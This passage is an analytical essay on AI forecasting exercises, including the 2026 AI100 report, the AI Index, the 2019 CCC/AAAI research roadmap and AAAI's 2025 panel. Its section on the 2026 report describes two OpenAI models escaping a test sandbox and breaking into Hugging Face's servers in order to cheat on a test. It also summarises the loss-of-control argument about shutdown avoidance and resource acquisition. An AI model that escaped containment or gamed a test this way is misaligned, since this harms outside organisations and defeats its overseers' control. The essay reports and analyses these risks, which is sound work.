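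With the new format, AI100 moved away from forecasting. Stone's panel had to describe a particular future year, whereas most of the standing questions are in the present tense. A panel can answer "What are the most important advances in AI?" without predicting anything. Repeating the questions makes successive answers easier to compare, but gives later readers fewer predictions to check.

### 2026: "AI Goes Mainstream"

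The full title of the third report is *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chairs the panel. Constantin notes that its other members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The panelists condensed their findings into 12 takeaways, which Smith lists in full.

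The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a leading model cost about $5 million to develop in 2021, and training one in 2026 costs close to $500 million. At that rate, the cost multiplies by about two and a half each year. The panelists think scaling is reaching its limits because good new training data is scarce and computing power for the largest models has become too expensive. They expect the next phase to depend more on efficient algorithms, smaller models and systems that spend longer reasoning before they answer.

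The argument about data is stronger than the argument about cost, since people have written only so much good text. Another hundredfold increase would bring the price of a leading model to $50 billion in 2031. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion for 2025 alone, so $50 billion would not clearly be unaffordable if companies expected to earn it back. And if scaling means using more computing power, part of what the panel describes as the end of scaling is still scaling, because a system that reasons for longer uses more computing power for each answer.

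One of the panel's main doubts is whether companies will earn back what they spend on AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, and by some estimates AI infrastructure accounted for half of that year's growth in US output. But the panelists found no clear effect of AI in companies' returns or in figures for the whole economy, and they concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". They warned of a possible bubble and of strain on energy and freshwater supplies. They noted that a few American and Chinese organizations dominate development at the frontier.

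The panel cites three results on employment, Infobae reports, which seem to conflict but may be compatible. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that by June 2026 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Anthropic, an AI company, found no extra unemployment in the exposed occupations but slower hiring of young people. A Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours worked. A company that stops hiring beginners reduces their employment without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who never gets a programming job may take a different job and so not count as unemployed. An average over all Danish workers could also hide a loss among the youngest.

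The panel was more positive about science. It cited faster research generally and the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, both of which recognized work connected with AI. It also said that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

The panelists think the public has had little say in a technology that affects billions of people, and they want societies to treat the direction of AI as a collective choice. Infobae cites figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, showing that 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The study's own procedure, however, does not include members of the public on its panel of specialists.

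### One question, two answers

The standing question about the most pressing dangers of AI best shows what the format can do. In 2021, Littman and colleagues began their answer with "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any problem when it is only a tool. They argued that people tend to regard a computer's decisions as neutral, even if the program learned from biased human decisions. They then discussed statistical risk scores in policing and the courts, disinformation that could threaten democracy, and discrimination in medicine. All of these harms occur because people trust a flawed system too much or use a system to deceive others.

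In a 2021 article for the World Economic Forum, a reader of the report wrote that its main concern was incompetent machines less intelligent than people, rather than malevolent machines more intelligent than people. By this account, worries about superintelligence and large-scale job losses were premature because they required AI far more capable than any that existed. That premise was true in 2021, but whether the worries were premature also depends on how long it takes to prepare. If a danger is ten years away and the necessary research takes ten years, the research needs to start now.

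By 2026 several of the dangers from the earlier answer had grown, and Wooldridge's panel could quantify them. Fake images, recordings and videos are now so convincing that people can no longer presume a photograph or recording is good evidence. Criminals clone voices for fraud and extortion. According to Infobae, the panel cites FBI figures that put US losses from internet scams and other online crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and attributes much of the increase to AI. The increase was a little over $4 billion, so most of the $21 billion would presumably have been lost without AI. Fake intimate images made without consent grew by 1,600% (to 17 times as many) between 2023 and 2025, though a growth rate alone doesn't show how common they were to begin with.

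Other harms in the 2026 report fit neither half of the contrast from 2021, because the machines that cause them are competent but not superintelligent. The panel describes two experiments in which AI caused harm by giving people what they wanted, without anyone having to be fooled about how well it worked. In one, published in *Science* in 2026, people who talked with an AI designed to agree with them became less willing to resolve conflicts and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred the flattering answers. In the other, published in *Nature* in 2025, participants could earn more by misreporting die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but the share who acted honestly fell to as little as 12% when they could delegate the task to an AI by giving it a general goal, such as making more money.

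The panel also thinks military AI has changed in kind, from a hypothetical possibility to a transformative force in active conflicts. According to Infobae, the panel found that lethal weapons have attacked without a person taking part in the decision. "Hypothetical" exaggerates the contrast with the past, since members of the AAAI panel in 2009 already believed that robots able to kill autonomously existed or soon would. The difference in 2026 is that armies are using AI in actual wars. The panel wants new rules of combat to prevent humanitarian disasters.

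The biggest change from 2021 is the finding that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Infobae describes two events that the report covers. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped the isolated environment where it was testing them and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they were trying to find a way to cheat on the test.

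The July incident is good evidence for part of the finding. A company temporarily lost control of AI systems, which took a route no one had authorized and harmed an outside organization. This is very close to the danger Russell and colleagues described in their research-priorities paper, where a system does something harmful because doing so helps it complete a task. The incident also shows the gap in the 2016 panel's reasoning, because a model can break into another company just to pass its current test, without any long-term goals.

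The incident is weaker evidence for the older science-fiction fears. As the panel points out, OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had switched off the usual safeguards, so the models were supposed to break into computers, though not that target. A containment failure that people notice and stop is also very different from large-scale loss of control, the possibility the AAAI panel had doubted. Someone could accept everything in the 2026 report and still think that outcome unlikely, but it would be hard to keep calling it science fiction.

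### The AI Index

AI100 also led to the AI Index, an annual publication that tracks the field's progress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) records that people working within AI100 conceived the Index, which HAI now runs as an independent initiative. The first edition appeared in 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. Its chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reproduces the founders' reason for starting the Index, which was that even experts had a hard time understanding and tracking progress across the field. A panel needs to understand that progress before it can forecast where AI is going.

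The index measures the recent past. Using it to forecast requires an assumption about how the measured quantity will change, and the data often don't show which assumption is right. For example, Lynch reports that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed 20% of the tasks in a test called Terminal-Bench in 2025 and 77.3% in 2026. If the score rises by the same number of points again, it will reach about 135% in 2027, which is impossible. If the odds of success multiply by the same factor again, it will reach about 98%. It might also stop at 85% because the remaining tasks are unusually hard or contain mistakes. All three assumptions fit both measurements, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the test and of AI systems.

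A score can also mislead people about other abilities. In the same edition of the index, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes and washing dishes. A forecast of household robots based on rising Terminal-Bench scores would assume that progress on computer tasks carries over to physical ones.

Even measuring the present requires choosing what to compare. Lynch reports that employment among US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. This is a fall over time in a single occupation, and it could include the effects of high interest rates or earlier overhiring. The AI100 panel's figure of 19% compares young workers in many occupations exposed to AI with young workers elsewhere, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. It therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, as long as nothing else affected the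 two groups differently.

The index records some of what happens between AI100 reports. A panel that meets in 2031 will be able to look up how test scores, investment and public opinion changed each year since 2026. But the index won't show what experts in 2028 expected to happen next, because annual statistics don't include expectations unless somebody collects them.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

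Repeating the study has already proved useful. The 2026 panel had to answer the same question about dangers as its predecessor, so readers can see that the professional view of loss of control changed from premature worry to emerging risk within five years. The panel also had to discuss its predecessor's record, which a one-off panel would have had no reason to do. Wooldridge's group acknowledged that the 2021 report had not foreseen ChatGPT, and Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk by Wooldridge on why the field's insiders had underestimated scaling.

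The comparison is less exact than the word "longitudinal" suggests, because AI100 puts its questions to different people each time. In medicine, a longitudinal study normally follows the same patients for years. A change in AI100's answers can come from a change in AI, in the profession's opinions or in the panel's membership. Toby Walsh served on both the 2021 and 2026 panels, and Julie Shah of MIT on the first two, but most members are new.

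Small panels make this a real problem. Suppose that exactly half of all AI researchers considered loss of control a pressing danger in both 2021 and 2026. If the committee had drawn its panels at random, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that most of the 17 members in 2021 disagreed with the statement and most of the 12 members in 2026 agreed with it. The results would then show a reversal even though opinion in the profession had not changed. The committee selects members deliberately, which can make panels differ more or less than random selection would. The July incident is independent evidence that circumstances changed on loss of control, but many of the standing questions have no comparable event. The committee could separate the causes better if it asked several members of the previous panel to answer the questions again alongside the new panel.

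Five years is also a long interval for this field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only 14 months after the 2021 report, which remained AI100's latest statement for another four years. If the cost of a leading model rose from $5 million to $500 million between the two editions, it doubled about every nine months. Wooldridge's panel ends its takeaways with a warning: "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". That warning doesn't help a government that wants to use the report in 2029. However, a longer interval makes panelists less likely to mistake a few exciting months for a trend.

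The lack of probabilities is the weakness AI100 could most easily correct. Infobae noticed that the panel finds no economic impact of AI in one chapter, but in another treats US productivity in 2025 as an early sign of one. Both may be reasonable readings of ambiguous data, and a joint report can include both because neither commits the panel to a number. Estimating the chance that AI would raise productivity growth by, say, half a percentage point by 2031 would have required the members to decide how much weight to give the early sign.

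The panel's main statement about the future has the same difficulty. In Smith's version, readers should expect the next five years to surprise them as much as the last five did if the current pace is sustained. Yet the first takeaway is that the method behind that pace is running into constraints, and the statement doesn't indicate how likely the panelists think the pace is to continue.

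## Research roadmaps written in workshops

AI100's panels mainly describe where AI stands and comment on where it seems to be heading. A research roadmap instead sets a goal for the field and identifies what has to happen first to reach it. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) does this for the period to 2040. Yolanda Gil, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman, its president-elect, led the work for CCC and AAAI.

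### How the roadmap came about

CCC was trying to repeat the success of a robotics research roadmap it had sponsored in 2009. Two years after that roadmap, the US government started the National Robotics Initiative, a funding program that many roboticists trace to it. In the summer of 2018, CCC decided that AI could use a similar roadmap, and it recruited AAAI as a partner (Computing Community Consortium, 2020). It also worked with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of academic computing research. CCC's event page for the first meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 1*, gives the purpose as helping to "prioritize research investments". NSF grants supported the work, so NSF was involved from the beginning in a roadmap whose requests it would later have to consider.

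The organizers held three two-day workshops between November 2018 and January 2019. One, on "integrated intelligence", dealt with combining separate abilities, such as language, planning and memory, in one system. Another, on "meaningful interaction", covered communication and cooperation between AI and people. The third, on "self-aware learning", covered systems that can identify the limits of what they have learned. Participants met as a whole group and in small groups, some of which discussed social needs and others technical problems. The workshop leaders then edited a report on each meeting and sent it to the participants for comment.

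On January 28, ten days after the last workshop, Gil, Selman and four workshop leaders presented a preliminary version to more than 500 people at a town hall during AAAI's conference in Honolulu. Ann Drobnis, director of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), wrote that week that they wanted feedback while they were still writing. They published a draft summary in March and the full 117-page draft on May 13, and the CCC asked for comments by May 28. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (Wright, 2019) announced the final text on August 7.

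This procedure was much more open than the one AAAI's 2008–2009 panel used, because outsiders could read the text and object before it was final. But they had only 15 days to check 117 pages, and by May the three workshop topics had already fixed the structure. A researcher who thought the whole approach was mistaken could do little more than suggest changes within it. In their account of the process, Gil and Selman wrote that they had incorporated many suggestions, but they did not say which ones they had rejected.

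Some of the advisers had taken part in earlier exercises. In the acknowledgments to the Computing Community Consortium's *Integrated Intelligence*, the organizers thank Eric Horvitz, Barbara Grosz and Stuart Russell. They also thank Henrik Christensen, who had led the robotics roadmap, and Peter Harsha, who ran CRA's government affairs office, both of whom knew how a research community uses a document to win funding.

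### From a patient's story to a research milestone

The roadmap begins with six "societal drivers", areas of life that AI could improve: health, education, business, science, social justice and policy, and national defense. Workshop participants illustrated them with 18 short stories about the 2030s and 2040, and after each story they listed the research problems to solve before it could come true. They then turned these problems into goals for 2040, with milestones after 5, 10 and 15 years. The roadmap ends with findings and recommendations.

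One of the stories is about Jane, who has type 1 diabetes, anxiety and a rare allergy to sesame. For years, her AI assistant has monitored her blood sugar, read her medical records, followed new research on diabetes and talked her through stressful situations. It identified her allergy early from her symptoms and a change in her diet, which kept her out of the hospital. With her permission, it contacts her doctor if her anxiety rises above an agreed level.

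The participants derived three research problems from Jane's story and two others about health. The assistant would need many abilities that work together predictably, broad knowledge of medicine and everyday life, and a way to adapt to one person over years or decades. According to CRA's web edition of the roadmap, the best AI systems in 2019 needed hundreds to thousands of engineers to build, maintain, tune and extend them. Nobody could assign a team of engineers to each patient, so the participants concluded that lifelong assistants would have to maintain themselves. To do that, a system needs a model of itself and data about its own performance, so that it can judge which parts of its knowledge are useful and when to learn instead of handling its user's requests.

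The roadmap sets these milestones for self-maintenance. The years assume a start in 2020, since the 20-year goals are for 2040.

| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 20% of maintenance and extension happens through users' interaction with the system, without an engineer redesigning it |
| 2030 | The share reaches at least 80%, and support staff do only periodic maintenance |
| 2035 | Routine inspections end, and staff step in only when the system or its users ask, which is seldom |
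| 2040 | Systems maintain themselves for years and adapt to new challenges with little or no help from their designers |

This is one of the better sets of milestones, because it has numbers and each step is a harder version of the one before. But it lacks resolution criteria, so the result depends on how the work is counted. Suppose Jane tells her assistant that she has become a vegetarian, which is an extension through ordinary use, and an engineer fixes a fault for ten million customers, which is maintenance. Counting each as one event will show that users do almost all the work, while counting hours of labor may show that they do almost none.

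Other milestones are harder to judge or depend on people outside research. By 2035 AI systems should handle unexpected situations "gracefully". By 2030 interpretable or explainable models should be required for all high-risk applications, which is mostly up to regulators and customers. In a few cases, reaching the first milestone would nearly achieve the final goal. The 2025 milestone for privacy is that systems using voice and vision preserve it, and the 2040 goal is that interfaces combining several such channels respect it.

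The stories are hopeful scenarios. In one, a contagious disease carried by mosquitoes breaks out in the United States in the summer of 2031. AI systems direct dozens of robotic laboratories, discover how the virus works and propose a vaccine, and within days the disease is under control. Faster discovery would be very valuable in such an outbreak, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, and the story leaves no time for this.

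### Institutions and people

To reach these goals, Gil and Selman asked for "substantial, sustained federal investment" over the whole 20 years. They proposed four kinds of shared national infrastructure:

| Proposal | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Open platforms | Datasets, software, stores of knowledge and test environments for universities, companies and government | No staffing figure in the summary |
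| Community challenges | Linked competitions that direct research toward important problems | No staffing figure in the summary |
| National AI Research Centers | Long-term research by groups of universities | About 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students, with funding for a decade |
| Mission-driven laboratories | Research in working settings such as hospitals, homes and schools | About 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors, 100–200 engineers, and 100 domain experts and staff, with funding for a decade |

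They also wanted AI courses from school onward, programs to keep researchers at universities, and training for engineers and technicians. They did not want the new money taken from existing grants for basic AI research, which they thought also needed to grow.

Their main argument was that AI research had become experimental and expensive. Companies had the data, specialized computers and engineers, and were hiring professors away from the universities. In the draft summary of March 2019, the Computing Community Consortium (2019) also pointed to Asian and European spending and claimed that strategic investments could keep the United States "the preeminent leader in AI". VentureBeat's *20 year AI research roadmap calls for lifetime assistants and national labs* (2019) accordingly presented the plan as a way to preserve the country's position. In the final summary, Gil and Selman dropped the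 sentence about leadership and mentioned foreign spending as a reason new US PhDs were taking jobs abroad.

### The forecast about general intelligence

The goals are conditional on effort and money, but in the introduction Gil and Selman made an unconditional forecast that after 20 years AI systems will still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They gave no reasons for this. The sentence comes at the end of a discussion of what "AI" means, where they warned readers not to assume that a program is generally intelligent because it can do one intelligent thing. The warning is sensible, but it concerns the systems of 2019, so it doesn't support a forecast about 2039.

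Two passages elsewhere in the roadmap could serve as an argument for a 20-year forecast. In the chapter on learning, participants said that machine learning mostly found correlations and that a small change in lighting could spoil its results. Developers often retrained systems from scratch, sometimes daily, and most conversational programs were "little more than chatbots". These weaknesses suggest that AI had a long way to go in 2019, but a 20-year forecast also depends on how fast AI would advance, which the passages don't show.

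Participants in the first workshop thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence, covering people and machines, would probably take much more than 20 years. They may have been right, but engineers can build things without a full theory of how they work. Steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

The forecast also fits badly with the roadmap's goals, because a single system that met them all might well count as AGI. By 2040, according to the roadmap, AI systems should hold long personal conversations, work in teams with people, and maintain themselves for years. They should also discover and explain new causal models good enough for a scientific journal, and show human-like thinking in complex social environments. By 2035 they should already reason about the ethics of their own and others' actions, "perhaps more efficiently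 than humans".

The most likely way to reconcile the two is that participants did not expect to reach all of their stretch goals. Each goal might instead belong to a different system, but the first workshop was about combining abilities in one. Gil and Selman may also have had a stricter idea of general intelligence, but the introduction doesn't define the term.

The roadmap assumes without argument that AGI is far off. Many researchers in 2019 would have agreed and seen no need for an argument. But not everyone AAAI had consulted agreed. One estimate from the 2008–2009 panel had human-level AI arriving in 20 years. In the chapter on learning, the participants called general AI the field's ultimate goal, and they expected complex systems to need human judgment and oversight "for the foreseeable future". The assumption matters because if general AI could come before 2040, a 20-year plan would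 need to cover what happens when it does.

### Planning backwards

Planners call the roadmap's method backcasting, a term the energy researcher John Robinson introduced in 1982. Backcasters pick a desirable future and work backward through what must come before it until they reach something people can start on now, whereas forecasters usually start from the present and ask where things are going. In the roadmap, Jane's assistant is the desirable future, self-maintenance is one of its requirements, and a system that learns a fifth of its changes from users is a first step toward self-maintenance.

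The method is useful when nobody is working on something the goal requires. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2019 might never have noticed that an assistant used for decades poses a maintenance problem. The method's weakness is that a milestone is necessary only on the route the planners have in mind, so a missed milestone is weak evidence that the goal will be late. Participants in the first workshop thought AI systems would get their knowledge of the world largely from open repositories of facts stored in a form that programs can reason with. They estimated that everyday cultural knowledge comes to about a billion facts and that professional knowledge could raise the total to ten billion. If a company instead trains a neural network on ordinary text and it learns much of the same knowledge, the goal gets closer while the milestones for repositories go unmet.

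### A forecast that is also a request

At the end of the chapter on interaction, Gil and Selman predict that in 20 years AI systems will communicate naturally with people of any language, dialect or ability, "if research is properly supported". That is a forecast and a request in one sentence. To get a plain forecast out of it, a reader needs three numbers: the chance of success with the funding (p₁), the chance without it (p₀), and the chance that the funding comes (q). The overall chance is then

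q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀.

If the funding has a 25% chance of coming, and natural communication has a 60% chance of being achieved with it and a 40% chance without it, the overall chance of achieving natural communication is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 45%. A funder cares instead about the 20 percentage points that the funding would add, but the roadmap gives neither figure, nor the probabilities needed to calculate them.

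People who ask for funding have an incentive to overstate the chance of progress with it (p₁) and understate the chance without it (p₀), because a large gap makes the money look well spent. Gil and Selman argued that p₀ was low. They wrote that most industrial AI research served advertising and product recommendation, and that without answers to foundational questions, AI applications in industry would "bring limited innovations". The case for public money depends heavily on this forecast about companies, because if companies could answer the foundational questions themselves, much of the roadmap would happen anyway.

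This incentive is hard to avoid, because the people who know a field well enough to plan its research are usually the ones who would receive the grants. A more serious problem is that the sentence doesn't say how much support is "proper". If AI systems still can't communicate naturally in 2040, a defender of the roadmap can always say the government spent too little.

### What the government did next

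Policy soon moved in the direction the roadmap had recommended. In October 2019, two months after the final text, NSF invited proposals for National AI Research Institutes. The first seven started in 2020, two of them with money from the Department of Agriculture, and each received about $20 million over five years. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave such institutes a basis in statute. It also set up a task force to plan a shared national resource of computing power and data for researchers. NSF opened a pilot of that resource in January 2024.

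The institutes resemble the roadmap's research centers, and the shared resource its open platforms, but the scale was very different. An institute with $20 million for five years has $4 million a year. Divided among the 800 faculty, engineers and students the roadmap described for a center, that would come to $5,000 per person. The government also committed money for five years at first, while Gil and Selman had asked for ten.

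It is hard to say how much of this the roadmap caused. CCC had a direct channel to NSF, and officials could have read the draft summary from March onward. But two months is little time to design a program with several other agencies, so NSF was probably preparing it while the authors were still writing. The government also had its own AI research strategy from 2016, and Gil and Selman described their roadmap as consistent with it and more specific. Similar policies could have come from that strategy without any workshops. The timing and resemblance show at most that the roadmap was part of the discussion that led to the institutes. An official's account of a decision that changed because of the roadmap would be stronger evidence.

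### Six possible futures in 2025

CCC returned to the subject six years later with a much shorter document. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) asked what might come after the current age of deep neural networks and large language models. The nine authors, who formed a CCC task force, held roundtables with AAAI fellows during and shortly after the society's conference in February and March 2025, and then with other AI researchers through the rest of March. They saw their work as complementary to AAAI's 2025 panel, which surveyed the society's members.

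The task force chose four criteria for a "future". It had to be a reasonably distinct approach, so that some research projects would fit it and others would not. It had to be possible but not necessarily likely. It had to include a means as well as an end, because people find it much easier to name abilities they would like AI to have than to name research that might produce them. And it had to respond to a specific technical issue, such as a weakness of current systems or a new technical opportunity. Six approaches met these criteria.

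| Future | Main idea | Hoped-for benefit | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Combine neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge | More reliable systems whose reasoning people can check | The two approaches represent knowledge in very different forms |
| Neuromorphic AI | Build hardware that imitates nerve cells | Small devices that use little power and respond quickly | Results can vary between runs and between machines |
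| Embodied AI | Let systems learn by acting in the physical world | A better grasp of objects, space, and cause and effect | Skills learned in simulation transfer poorly to reality |
| Multi-agent AI | Divide work among specialized AI agents that check one another | Better accuracy on complex, changing tasks | Agents need common protocols and ways to settle conflicts |
| Human-centered AI | Design systems from the start to work with people | Teams that achieve more than people or AI alone | Social understanding has to be part of the foundation |
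| Quantum AI | Use quantum computers for search, optimization and simulation | Faster solutions and more accurate physical models | Current machines are small, and converting data is slow and error-prone |

The participants in the 2019 roadmap agreed on a goal and set dates for the steps towards it, whereas Jensen and colleagues, in 2025, described several directions without dates or milestones and did not use the term AGI. The 2019 participants were also sent the workshop reports for comment. Jensen and colleagues listened to the roundtables and then wrote up their own views, which they explicitly did not attribute to the people they had consulted. They added that they were "not trying to predict the future". The lack of dates and milestones makes the later document less useful for measuring progress, but together with the disclaimer it also makes the document harder to mistake for a forecast.

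Jensen and colleagues nevertheless made one prediction, that a shift to a new approach is "virtually inevitable" at some point. They reasoned that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated AI research for a time, and each gave way to something that built on it. Three cases are some evidence that dominant approaches don't last, but little evidence of when the next change will come. The prediction can't be proven wrong, because it comes with no date and no rule for telling a new approach from an improved old one.

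Multi-agent AI shows why such a rule matters. Jensen and colleagues contrasted it with large language models, which they said typically work as single, centralized systems. But they also cite an article by Anthropic engineers about a research system made of several cooperating agents, each running on a large language model. This system organizes the current technology in a new way, and if it succeeded, people could reasonably disagree about whether the predicted shift had happened.

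The authors also thought that scaling deep neural networks had a limited future, for much the same reasons as the AI100 panel of 2026. They quoted the opposite view from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic curve, going from $100 million to $1 billion brings the same gain as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Altman saw this as good news because the gains continue predictably for as long as someone pays. A skeptic would see diminishing returns, since each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. The two sides can therefore agree on the curve but disagree about how much the next step is worth and whether anyone will pay for it.

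As evidence of other limits, Jensen and colleagues cited tests, one of them from 2023, in which language models did badly at planning and at reasoning about causes. These results show what particular models could not do at the time, but a later model of the same kind may do better. Jensen and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they expected deep networks to keep improving and saw no clear sign of when progress would level off.

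Like the 2019 roadmap, the 2025 document ends with a case for federal funding. Jensen and colleagues again argued that companies concentrate on short-term products, and they warned that the next AI revolution could be centered in other countries. But they also had a better argument than the roadmap's, because it doesn't depend on knowing which research will succeed. Governments had supported work on neural networks for decades, as one of several alternatives, before anyone could foresee how well they would do. If six approaches each have an independent 10% chance of leading to a major advance, a funder who supports one has a 10% chance of success, while a funder who supports all six has a 47% chance of at least one success. Supporting all six is better as long as a sixth of the budget is enough to give each approach its 10% chance. A sixth may not be enough for quantum computers or robots,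 which need expensive equipment and large teams.

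## The 2025 panel and its member survey

In the same months that Jensen and colleagues held their roundtables for CCC, AAAI finished a larger look-ahead exercise, the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, led it. Invited experts wrote chapters on 17 topics, and AAAI surveyed its wider community about the same topics. Rossi could therefore publish figures on how researchers' opinions divided, which the chairs of the 2008–2009 panel had not done. Most of the press coverage focused on the finding that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

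### Panel and procedure

Rossi invited 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. According to AAAI (2025), the whole panel met online monthly, chapter teams held extra calls, and the panel met in person for a full day in January 2025. Another 15 researchers contributed to particular chapters. The report came out in March. Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, a page for the webinars that followed, gives the panel's size as 25, presumably including Rossi.

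In Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, recalls that she and Rossi first discussed possible topics and panel members, and that the group then settled the main areas and suggested further experts. Ellison thought the timing was right because AI was again getting a lot of media attention and AAAI could point out how much research remained to be done. AAAI wrote the report in non-technical language for policymakers, funding agencies and journalists, among others. Researchers have some stake in the answer to the question about scaling, since their new ideas would be less useful if the field needed only bigger computers.

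On the panel, Rossi worked at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano at Sony, but most of the other members were professors. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia employed five of the additional contributors. Nobody in either group listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, so two of the companies that had bet most heavily on scaling had no part in writing about its prospects.

### Ethics and safety

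*Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) has 17 chapters, each with the same five parts: main takeaways, context and history, current state and trends, research challenges, and community opinion. None of these parts requires a forecast. The challenges are mostly open questions or tasks for researchers, without dates.

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They begin by explaining why AI researchers so seldom talk about the distant future. The field had gone through several "winters" after promising too much, so its members learned to avoid speculation and left it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. This caution probably also helps explain why the societies' documents contain so few dates.

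Conitzer and Russell wrote that as AI came into wide use, people with concerns about it mostly split into two communities. One considered what might happen when machines became more capable than people. The other studied immediate harms, such as unfair discrimination by risk-assessment programs, and had somewhat more support among academics. Some members of the second community suspected companies of emphasizing extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from damage they were already doing. Conitzer and Russell wondered whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity. They also considered the division artificial, because a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today, and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong as well as dangerous.

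The chapter also sets out the argument for expecting a loss of control, an argument that AAAI's 2009 report had dismissed without explaining. It builds on two points from Russell and colleagues' research-priorities paper, that designers can easily state an objective wrongly and that a system has reason to avoid being switched off. Conitzer and Russell call the difficulty of stating objectives the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. They add that almost any objective gives a system reason to acquire resources, and that people could not stop a system more capable than themselves. The chairs quote Alan Turing's 1951 conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

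The most doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that an advanced system will relentlessly pursue a single stated objective. Developers train today's language models on examples and feedback, and partly steer them with plain English, rather than giving them one formula to maximize in the world. Conitzer and Russell mention an instruction to choose the answer that sounds most like something a peaceful, ethical and wise person would say, and they note that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea that this could work. But they call current methods "extremely brittle" and question whether any of them is the right way to proceed. If they are right, the Midas problem remains in a different form, because a system that has learned good behavior from examples may still behave badly in a situation the examples didn't cover.

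On immediate harms, the chapter describes romance scammers who use AI to change their faces during live video calls. It also mentions researchers who made a program for designing harmless molecules generate highly toxic ones by reversing the sign of one quantity. Such programs score each candidate molecule and subtract points for toxicity, so adding those points instead makes them search for poisons. Misusing an existing useful program can therefore take little extra work, although someone would still have to make the poison in a laboratory.

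One of the research questions at the end of the chapter is what early warning signs might show that AI systems are escaping human control. AAAI's 2009 panel had considered telling the public how unlikely that was. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel, were also on the 2025 panel, but Conitzer and Russell led the chapter and AAAI presents the findings as the opinions of panel members, so this doesn't show that Horvitz and Selman had changed their minds.

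### AGI, and the gap between perception and reality

Three well-known outsiders contributed to the chapter on AGI: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who now works largely on AI risk, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. The chairs of the chapter on reasoning also discuss AGI, asking whether AGI-level reasoning will take breakthroughs beyond both large language models and symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Alan Mackworth comes closest to an answer in his chapter on embodied AI, meaning systems that act in the physical world. He writes that nobody can yet build such a system with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so. He doesn't predict when this will happen.

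Rossi was wary of the term AGI. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," she said in IBM's *Beyond big models*. She added that if AGI implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead. The differing definitions matter for the survey because respondents with a demanding definition had more reason to call AGI unlikely.

The chapter on perception and reality, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT, compares what people believe AI can do with what it can actually do. In the report's introduction, Rossi complained that traditional and social media often carry contradictory statements about AI research, which confuse readers. In the survey, 79% of respondents said that perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. The figure does not show whether they thought people overestimate or underestimate AI. Someone who thinks investors expect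 too much and someone who thinks politicians have failed to notice recent progress could both give this answer. Most respondents may well have had hype in mind, since robotics offers plenty of examples of exaggeration.

### The survey and its respondents

AAAI's staff prepared and sent out the survey, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Most respondents (67%) were mainly affiliated with universities, and 19% with corporate research. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The 2026 AI100 panel named both Chinese and American organizations at the frontier of AI, so a survey with only about 95 respondents from Asia may miss a good deal of opinion there.

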